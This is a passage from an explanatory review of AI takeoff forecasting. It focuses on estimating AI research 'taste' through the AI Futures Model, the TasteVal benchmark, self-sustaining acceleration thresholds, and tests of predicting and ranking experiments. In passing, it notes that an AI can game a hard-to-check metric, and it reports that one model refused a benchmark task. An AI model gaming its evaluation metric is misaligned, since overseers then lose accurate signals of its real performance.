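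Kwa also questions whether the scale means anything far above the human range. Nine standard deviations above the median corresponds to a taste of about 3.7³, or 50, and Kwa has "no idea" whether such a researcher would find ideas 50 times as good. The model relies on values like this, since it places a superintelligent AI researcher, defined as in *AI 2027*, 9.3 standard deviations above the median. The modelers replied that they put an upper limit on taste, so that it grows more slowly than the exponential scale implies, and that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range. They tested the human range with a survey of 12 people, which should give a ratio of 1 if each standard deviation is worth as much near the top as it is lower down. The median was 1.01 assuming a pool of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100, though they advise taking this with "a huge grain of salt".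 Even a perfect survey of this kind would cover only people, so the values above 3.7 remain an extrapolation.

Kwa also suggests that coding ability and taste may be two ends of one continuum, running from small tasks to large ones, because writing a function involves small decisions about what to try and running a year-long project involves large ones. If so, an AI that could do all of a lab's coding, including the longest projects, would already have considerable taste, and the superhuman researcher would soon follow the automated coder. The model partly allows for this by correlating how quickly the two abilities improve. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than those in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations.

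Taste is also hard to separate from throughput. A superhuman researcher might learn to run experiments with less compute, and Kwa wasn't sure whether that differs from having better taste. A forecaster could count this gain under either taste or throughput, but should count it only once.

Another commenter objects to making taste depend on effective compute at all. On this view, taste is a sense of which experiments will be informative, and researchers can only learn it from experiments, their own or other people's. It also goes out of date as research moves into areas where the old lessons don't hold. Reading every textbook would give an AI a good start but wouldn't keep its taste current. If this is right, scarce compute slows research both by limiting the number of experiments and by limiting what AI learns about choosing them. Taste would also be specific to a field, so a forecaster couldn't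 assume that an AI with good taste in one kind of research has it in another.

### What changed in November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic let the modelers check their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Attributing to AI 80% of the amount above 1 in METR's central estimate of 1.9 gives about the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

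Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and parameter distributions but discarded the simulations that didn't match the 1.7. In the median remaining simulation, AI taste already equaled that of a median researcher in September 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later. The group also tried a simpler method, extending the recent growth of taste in a straight line with no further speedup from automation. This gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty in the parameters. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong.

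The September figure for taste is weaker evidence than it may look. Under the averaging rule, AI with median taste improves a lab's taste by only 12%, so nearly all of a 1.7-fold speedup must come from other sources, mainly coding. A lab whose agents had no taste could show almost the same speedup. The filtering therefore constrains the taste estimate mostly through the assumption that coding and taste improve together. The figure is inferred from the model, not from measurements of the taste of Anthropic's systems.

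How fast taste is rising matters even more. According to ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), a LessWrong post that builds on the update, the November model has taste rising by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. That is nearly the distance from the median researcher to the best. An AI at the median in September 2026 would therefore need a little over a year to match the best researcher at the 2025 pace. If progress is now twice as fast, it would need about six months, which roughly reproduces the February date.

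Three standard deviations are about 1.8 doublings of taste. If *β* is still 0.315, *m* exceeds *β* unless effective compute was doubling at least 5.8 times a year in 2025, a 56-fold annual increase. Growth that fast seems unlikely, so a forecaster who accepts both the 3 standard deviations and the older *β* is probably assuming a taste-only singularity, even if they don't mean to.

ronbodkin thinks the single slope is a mistake, because some kinds of taste are much easier to train than others. The post separates two of them:

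- Transfer is how much of a gain found in a small experiment survives at full scale. A lab finds out when it runs the large experiment, so AI can learn from the result.
- Validity is how well the metric reflects what the lab really wants. This is hard to check, and an AI can game the metric in the meantime.

In ronbodkin's baseline, taste for transfer improves by 3 standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace, and taste for validity by 0.5. On the human scale, these are factors of 3.6 and 1.2 a year. The model then predicts that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks in February 2029. If both kinds of taste improve by 3 standard deviations a year, the date is June 2027. The 0.5 is an assumption, so the twenty-month difference mainly shows how much the predicted date depends on it.

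There is also a dispute about whether AI caused the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experimental compute is a likely driver. Growth depends on T·X, so a faster pace could come from better taste or more experimental compute. With *α* = 0.7, as in the earlier example, about five times as much experimental compute doubles throughput with no change in taste or coding. To the extent that Tadepalli is right, the 1.7 is too high and the simulations that match it have AI that is too capable. Tadepalli adds that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show how quickly such AI would become superhuman at everything else, where it may have to collect data from outside the lab.

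### Models without a taste scale

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Houlden instead convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers in parallel. Their model starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. More efficient software then lets the same chips run more workers, and progress accelerates if the larger workforce produces the next doubling of efficiency in less time than the last one took. They base their estimates mainly on trends in how much less compute AI needs to reach the same performance, then adjust them upward because AI also gets better at a fixed amount of compute.

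The AI Futures Model treats parallel workers as a less natural unit than taste, and its throughput formula shows why. If compute is ignored, a hundred times as many workers make research ten times as fast, so a taste of 3.7 is equivalent to 3.7², or about 14, times as many workers. Once compute is a constraint, with *α* = 0.7, a lab would need about 200,000 times as much coding labor to match a 3.7-fold improvement in taste, and no amount of labor could match an improvement of more than tenfold. This comparison is a little unfair to Davidson and Houlden, whose extra workers are researchers and can think about which experiments to run as well as write code. But it is still hard for many people thinking in parallel to match one person who has better judgment. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which finds that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after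 AI has automated research. The stronger such limits are, the more workers it takes to match a given improvement in taste.

Parallel workers are the better unit when labor limits research, or when the available evidence is about efficiency and headcount. They also suit forecasts that must end in an amount of labor, such as quality-adjusted labor. When compute is scarce, it is safer to keep taste as a separate multiplier and convert it to workers only at the end, for a stated amount of compute.

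A simpler option is to leave taste out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this with a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up. The model also uses the Jones equation for software efficiency, but research progress depends only on labor and compute. Its main quantity is *f*, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. As software improves, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve toward 100% but never reaches it. Because humans must still do the remaining tasks, as in Kwa's formula for coding, labor becomes at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive, or at most 100 times at 99% automation.

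This approach has advantages before full automation. It has fewer parameters to guess, and a company can observe what share of its work AI does much more easily than it can observe anyone's taste. But it treats each task as either automated or not, so it can't represent AI that does a task badly. Suppose choosing and interpreting experiments takes 20% of researchers' time and AI can do everything else. Then *f* is 0.8 and labor is 5 times as productive. Now suppose AI can also choose experiments, but its choices are half as valuable as the researchers' would be. If the forecaster counts the task as automated, the calculated gain rises far above 5 and ignores the loss in quality. If not, the gain stays at 5, even though a lab with plenty of compute might do better by letting the AI choose and running many more experiments.

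## Measuring taste by how little compute a researcher needs

Until October 2026, forecasters who included taste in their forecasts had to estimate its value from surveys or from trends in other skills. That month, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the experimental taste of 20 AI models against that of human experts. It measures taste by compute, so a researcher who reaches the same result with half the GPU time counts as having twice the taste. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who work on the AI Futures Model, supported the design. However, forecasters can't put the results directly into that model's equations, because the benchmark and the model use different units, and the choice of conversion can reverse the conclusion.

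### How TasteVal separates judgment from coding

In each run, the model being tested acts as the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on one Nvidia H100 (a data-center GPU) and reports the results. The Researcher then interprets the report and describes the next experiment. Two monitoring agents keep the roles separate. One rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder. The other rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next. Every Researcher is paired with the same Coder, so differences in score should come from how well the Researcher designs and interprets experiments.

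Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web text in nine languages, to train a small language model whose design is fixed. The score is that model's average prediction error, with all nine languages weighted equally. Chinese has 1.47 billion tokens in the pool and Zulu has 12 million, so the Researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter everything else. In the paper's sample exchange, the Researcher first gives each language an equal share with no filtering, so that later experiments can show what better selection adds.

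A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Thinking uses no GPU time, so a Researcher can deliberate until the 120 hours run out. It sees its score on one set of data during the run, but its final score comes from a hidden test set.

For the human baseline, the project recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. The experts then directed the same Coder under the same budgets, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

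### Computing the multiplier

A researcher's compute multiplier is the experimental compute a reference researcher needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute this researcher needs to reach it. Suppose the reference is the best expert on a task, who uses all 40 hours and finishes with a score of 1. If a model passes that score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2, even if it goes on to finish at 1.5.

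Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison always uses the lower final score. If another model uses its 40 hours and reaches only 0.6, a score the expert passed after 8 hours, its multiplier is 8/40 = 0.2. A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean over its runs and then over the tasks, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1.

This rule ignores anything a model achieves after overtaking the expert (so the 1.5 above has no effect), and it can't distinguish between models that never match the expert's first submission. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date: GPT-4, Opus 5.0 or the experts, to whom they assign Opus 4.8's release date. They then convert each result to a multiple of the experts' efficiency. For example, if a new model is 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus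 5.0 is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is about 1.95.

### What the models achieved

The table gives some of the results at each model's standard setting in the study. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak submission gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
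| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 is clearly better than the experts. It refused one of the eight tasks, but this hardly matters, since scoring everyone on the other seven gives it a multiplier of 2.25. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. An unusual task tends to shift all the models' multipliers in the same direction, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single multiplier.

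The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) until December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was released, and has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since then. This sharp bend in the trend holds up in most of the paper's checks. Without the two newest models, 82% of resampled datasets still show the bend, and the recent doubling time remains about 3 months.

Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in growth rate. The compute multiplier can grow faster than the score because progress on a task slows down as a run goes on. Suppose the expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 0.5, and one that finishes at 1 has a multiplier of 1. The score rises by 11% and the multiplier doubles. Part of the multiplier's acceleration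 since December could therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the experts' curves, where a slightly better result takes the expert many more GPU hours. This explanation is supported by the fact that the multiplier's doubling time gets longer when Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the runs short, at a point where scores are presumably still rising steeply. A lab that is short of compute still benefits from the savings, but a forecaster shouldn't expect the quality of results to double every three months.

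The models compare more favorably with experts on cost than on GPU hours. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary. Some of that difference could be spent on more thinking. When the researchers prevented Opus 5.0 from idling between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 (0.86 to 2.18) and its runs cost 53% more. In those runs, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment.

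Separating the roles doesn't seem to have hidden much ability. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it also did the coding and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

### Where the experts still did better

Transcripts show a weakness in how models interpret results. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then discarded any one-off gain smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway, whereas the experts typically changed one thing at a time.

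To look for originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published components, "modified" ones change the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contain a component that isn't in the literature. None of these submissions were invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI is less original than people, since forty hours on one GPU with a clear target may not reward invention. It still matters for extrapolation, because further gains may require new ideas, and these data give no evidence that models can produce them.

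All eight tasks also come with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. For four of them, the team made a version that withholds the scoring function. The Researcher knows that a hidden score exists but not how it is computed, and has no validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score when they set the baseline, so 0.54 and 0.057 are lower bounds on the models' multipliers relative to experts who also lacked it.

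If the halving is real, it amounts to only three months of progress at the recent pace. The two models' results fell by similar proportions even though one model is much better than the other, so there is no sign that taste improves more slowly without a score. However, both models worked without a score by building their own tests, which is possible only when the goal is clear enough to guess what a good test would be.

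### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Takeoff models need an estimate of how much taste improves for a given gain in general capability, so a doubling time in months isn't enough. Jaffe and Sherburn measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark wouldn't work because old AI models score near zero on the hard ones and new AI models score near 100% on the easy ones.

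*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which borrows from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who sat different exams. Every model gets a capability, and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. An increase in capability from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one.

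Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Those two numbers are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate from Epoch AI's data that ECI rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). That is 4.5 points per doubling of compute, or 15 points per tenfold increase.

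Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before. ECI rose by about 13.5 points a year before GPT-5.2 (15.7 points in 14 months) and has risen by about 18 a year since, so general capability sped up by only about a third. The rest of the acceleration in taste comes from a 3.4-fold increase in how much taste improves with each ECI point. A forecaster who extrapolates from the 4.6-point figure assumes that this increase is permanent, based on less than a year of models.

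### Substituting the measurement into the AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the AI Futures Model with the parameters Kokotajlo published in August 2026, but had taste double every 4.6 ECI points, their own estimate, instead of about every 8. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone keeps accelerating progress, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

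The authors call this a naive extrapolation and list what it assumes:

- The doubling every 4.6 points continues for as long as the forecast runs.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as problem selection, improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's August distributions hold for everything else.
- Taste improves as fast per ECI point in a frontier lab as it does on one GPU with quick scoring.

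Lifland and colleagues replaced the August forecasts in November, so both dates are outdated and the size of the shift is more useful than either one.

A rough calculation shows why the slope matters so much. In the earlier notation, a taste-only singularity requires *m*, the number of taste doublings per doubling of effective compute, to exceed *β*, for which Lifland's median was 0.315. If effective compute adds 4.5 ECI points per doubling, TasteVal's recent slope gives *m* = 4.5/4.6, or 0.98. The slope from before December 2025 gives 4.5/15.7, or 0.29. The old trend falls just short of the threshold, and the new one exceeds it about threefold. (The simulations use their own conversion from ECI to effective compute and draw many parameters at random, so these numbers won't reproduce the 51% and 88%.)

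### Converting the multiplier into the model's taste

The substitution treats a doubling of the compute multiplier as a doubling of *T*, the model's taste term. This is reasonable for a lab that runs one experiment after another on fixed hardware, as in a TasteVal run. If the lab gets every result in half the time, it does twice as much research in a month.

Frontier labs, however, run many experiments at once, and nobody in TasteVal had to choose a large batch of experiments to start together. More time gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only gives more experiments in each round. A multiplier of 2 means that a researcher needs half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't imply that a lab could do the same research in the same time with half its chips.

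A forecaster might still treat the multiplier as extra chips. In the AI Futures Model's throughput formula, with the illustrative weight on compute used earlier (α = 0.7), doubling the chips multiplies research effort by only 1.37, which is 0.45 of a doubling. Research effort would then double about every 10 ECI points (4.6/0.45). This is slower than the doubling every 8 points in Kokotajlo's parameters, so the same measurement would make a taste-only singularity less likely.

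Problem selection can have a similar effect. TasteVal gives every Researcher its problem, so the results don't measure whether a model would have chosen one worth solving. If overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental taste and problem selection, and problem selection doesn't improve at all, overall taste would double every 9.2 points. Problem selection is much more likely to improve than not, but there is little reason to expect it to improve at exactly the same rate as experimental taste. For instance, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that Fable 5 has 60% agreement with experienced researchers on which safety research proposals are better, compared with an estimated 77% between humans.

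| Assumption | ECI points per doubling of taste |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters | about 8 |
| TasteVal since December 2025, multiplier entered as *T* | 4.6 (3.1–8.8) |
| Same, but problem selection counts for half and stands still | 9.2 |
| Same, but multiplier entered as extra chips | about 10 |
| TasteVal before December 2025, multiplier entered as *T* | 15.7 |

The rise from 51% to 88% corresponds to the second row. Even in that row, the upper end of the interval is slightly slower than Kokotajlo had assumed.

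A forecaster who needs the current level of AI taste, not just its slope, also has to change the reference researcher. *T* is 1 for the median researcher at an AI company, but TasteVal's multiplier is 1 for the best expert on each task. With 24 experts and eight tasks, there are three experts per task on average. If the experts were typical of such a company and differed only in taste, the best of three would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the median, which is a taste of 1.4 on the model's scale. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 would then be about 3.3 times the median. A forecaster who treated the baseline as a median researcher would instead set *T* to 2.3, and one who treated it as the best researcher in a thousand, with a taste of 3.7, would set it to 8.5.

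The 3.3 is itself uncertain, because the best of three attempts partly reflects luck, and treating the multiplier as extra chips would lower the figure to about 2.1. Both figures are well above the median researcher's level, which Lifland and colleagues inferred for September 2026. The difference may arise because most of the advantage disappears when problems are large, slow to score and not chosen in advance, which seems plausible given how the tasks were designed.

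The multiplier compares GPU hours, and one based on value per experiment would be different. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and the experts about 49, from the same 40 hours. Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less GPU time and, if experiments were spread evenly over a run, nearly five times fewer experiments. A forecaster who enters 2.3 should therefore count throughput in GPU hours. Counting experiments would mix the two units and make models that bundle several training runs into one experiment look less productive than they are.

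### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI could keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in human labor or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log software efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The last quantity is the 6.5 from above, assuming that better software raises capability just as more training compute does. The gain in research effort per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154.

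As in the taste-only singularity, better AI has to outpace the growing difficulty of improvements. When software efficiency doubles, ECI rises by 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the lab needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. To double over 4.5 points, research effort must grow by about 15% per ECI point.

They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they think the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate the latest value.

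The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The figures Cunningham and colleagues collect for software progress include one of tenfold a year, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of the calculation because they don't know how large that share is.

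In their model, more capable AI helps by getting more research work out of each unit of inference compute (the chips that run the AI researchers). They leave research taste to future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second channel, through which AI also gets more out of each unit of experimental compute. A doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of ln 2/4.6, or 0.151 per point. The total gain per point is then

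γ × (share of spending on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share of spending on experiments)

where γ is the gain per point in the quality of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, based on how far extra inference compute can substitute for a better model.

This treats the multiplier as extra experimental compute, the cautious conversion that the AI Futures substitution didn't use. It also assumes that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. For example, one couldn't add 0.151 to the 9%, because staff who reported a fourfold gain may have already counted Claude's help with designing experiments.

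Suppose AI does all the research, no research spending goes to people, and the lab divides its budget equally between AI researchers and experiments. With γ at 0.225, the middle of the range, the total is 0.188, which is above the threshold of 0.154, so progress sustains itself. A lab that spent everything on experiments would just miss the threshold, at 0.151. The condition holds for almost any split if γ is above about 0.21, as it is in most of the estimated range. The interval around 4.6 points per doubling makes this result less secure. At the slow end of the interval, 8.8 points per doubling, the taste gain drops to 0.08, and progress sustains itself under the equal split only if γ is above 0.23.

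Full automation matters more. If a third of spending still goes to people and the rest is split equally, the total with γ at 0.225 is 0.125, which is too low. With people at a third of spending, the condition holds only in the upper half of the range for γ, and it fails throughout the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training models, and that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A lab with that budget would be well past the 30% limit. On these numbers, its progress would not be self-sustaining while people still accounted for a third of spending, even if experimental taste doubled every three months.

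## Testing whether models can predict and rank experiments

A TasteVal run can take 40 GPU hours, and the Researcher never has to choose its own problem. In other tests of taste, which take less compute, a model predicts which of two ideas will work, ranks its own proposals, anticipates what a field will pursue, or picks the next step in a real project. Some of these tests also cover problem selection. Most of their scores are percentages, and a forecaster needs further assumptions to convert any of them into a taste multiplier.

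### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave language models and human experts descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. They had to predict which idea would win on more benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair, and their results, came from the same conference paper, so that differences in experimental setup wouldn't decide the winner. The best system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a search tool for papers. Every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

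Almost a year later, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and fine-tuned much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters.

| Study | Predictor | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
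| | Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 45 | 64.4% |
| | Untuned GPT-4.1 with search | 1,585 | about 52% |
| | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with search | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Mule and colleagues | Untuned 8B models | 869 | 20–30% |
| | Untuned GPT-5 | 869 | 61.1% |
| | Best fine-tuned 8B model | 869 | 77.1% |

The experts did no better than a coin toss, although most had published on the topic they judged and they spent about nine minutes on each prediction. But 45 pairs is a small sample. The fine-tuned system got 29 right and the best experts got 27, so this is weak evidence that AI beats the best people. (The 27 is also a little flattering, because Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic by their score on these same pairs.)

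The scoring is stricter than the percentages suggest. Both studies gave a model each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, while one that always picks the same idea in both orders, but is right only half the time, scores 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing. However, if an untuned model's choice changed with the order on a fifth of the pairs, a score of 52% means it was right on 65% of the others. So untuned models may have had some skill even in 2025.

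The 77.1% is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because Mule and colleagues didn't split their main data by date. Their model was trained and tested on different ideas from the same periods, so it could learn which kinds of methods were winning at the time, which someone making a real forecast wouldn't know yet. On a second test, of 705 pairs from outside language processing with results published in 2024 or later, the same fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both the field and the dates changed, so one can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing that information. Some of the skill does transfer, since another version of their model scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues.

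Testing on unpublished ideas is the best protection against hindsight. Wen and colleagues had access to 35 such ideas, and other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Their system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed to beat their baselines, always predicting failure would also score well.

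To turn an accuracy into a multiplier, a forecaster has to decide how much worse the losing idea is. Suppose it is worth a fraction *v* of the winner, and a lab can afford to run only one idea from each pair. A predictor with accuracy *p* then raises the average value of the lab's experiments, compared with picking at random, by a factor of

2 × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*] / (1 + *v*)

With *p* = 0.77, the multiplier over a random picker is 1.54 if the losing idea is worthless and 1.18 if it is worth half as much as the winner. Relative to the best experts on the 45 pairs, the fine-tuned system's multiplier is at most 64.4/60, or about 1.07.

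### Ranking candidates inside a working agent

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of prediction helps an agent with limited compute. Their agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 machine learning tasks. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and ranked the candidates, so any improvement had to come from better selection.

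With random selection, the agent's average score after 24 hours was 0.684, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. With the tournament, it reached 0.684 after 14.9 hours and 0.711 after 24. The ranking was therefore equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 1.6 over random selection. This is the most direct conversion from ranking skill to compute in any of these studies, but the effect is only just statistically significant. A randomly chosen run with the tournament beat one without it 59% of the time, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 50.7%.

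Foster and colleagues also calculated how well the agent would do with a perfect ranker. If it could run all 15 candidates, keep the one with the best validation score and count only that run against its budget, it would finish at 0.748. The tournament achieved about 42% of this possible improvement. A second version, which ran five-minute pilot experiments before choosing, finished at 0.729 and achieved about 70%.

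The pilots helped because predicting results from descriptions and code is hard. On 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs, three frontier models picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agents that could run pilots were right 79% of the time with five minutes and 84% with four hours. A lab can therefore use compute to make up for some of the judgment its models lack. Designing a good pilot still takes taste. Pilots that used all the data predicted the outcome better than those that used a sample, and removing the learning-rate schedule to simplify a run made the predictions much worse.

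### Ranking one's own proposals

Someone else had set the goal in these tests, but *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, choose their own questions. Each model read seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026, so recent that there was little follow-up work to copy. It worked on each paper once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result to pass, estimated the probability of passing, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU for each.

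Model judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. About three in five experiments from the four larger models met this standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. Only 73 of the 194 went beyond the original paper in a way the judges considered non-obvious, and only 5% of all completed experiments opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote the same experiment first, both alone and in teams.

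The agents were worse at choosing among their proposals than at making them. Their top choice was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the proposal they wrote first did about as well. The top choice was ahead by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), and the two were the same proposal in 47% of cases. The top choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

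If three in five experiments are good, a researcher who always picks a good one gets 1.7 times as much from each experiment as one who picks at random. Kanke found no sign that the agents' rankings produced any of this gain. A forecaster could reasonably assume that an agent's chosen experiment is about as valuable as its average proposal.

The agents shouldn't be judged too harshly. Every experiment was going to run regardless of its rank, so the test gave them little reason to rank carefully. No people took the test, so it doesn't show that researchers would have chosen better. A lab could also skip the ranking and run everything, since a single agent's five experiments cost about $15 in total, including the cost of proposing them.

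The agents' probability estimates were better than a base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five descriptions. The agents' own reading and search therefore gave them no clear advantage in forecasting. The share of experiments that pass their thresholds is also not a good measure of taste. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. The three that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, but the fourth required 8 and failed.

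### Matching what a field went on to publish

Model judges decided which of Kanke's experiments were valuable, whereas Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used human researchers' choices as the standard. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared the proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

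A language model summarized each paper and proposal in five parts: contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a paper and a proposal agreed on each part. Agreement counts for more on parts that papers rarely share. If a fraction *p* of the human papers share a part with some other human paper, that part gets a weight of −log₂ *p*. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so matching an approach counts about 2.5 times as much as matching a problem. The final score is the weighted share of the human papers' parts that at least one proposal matched.

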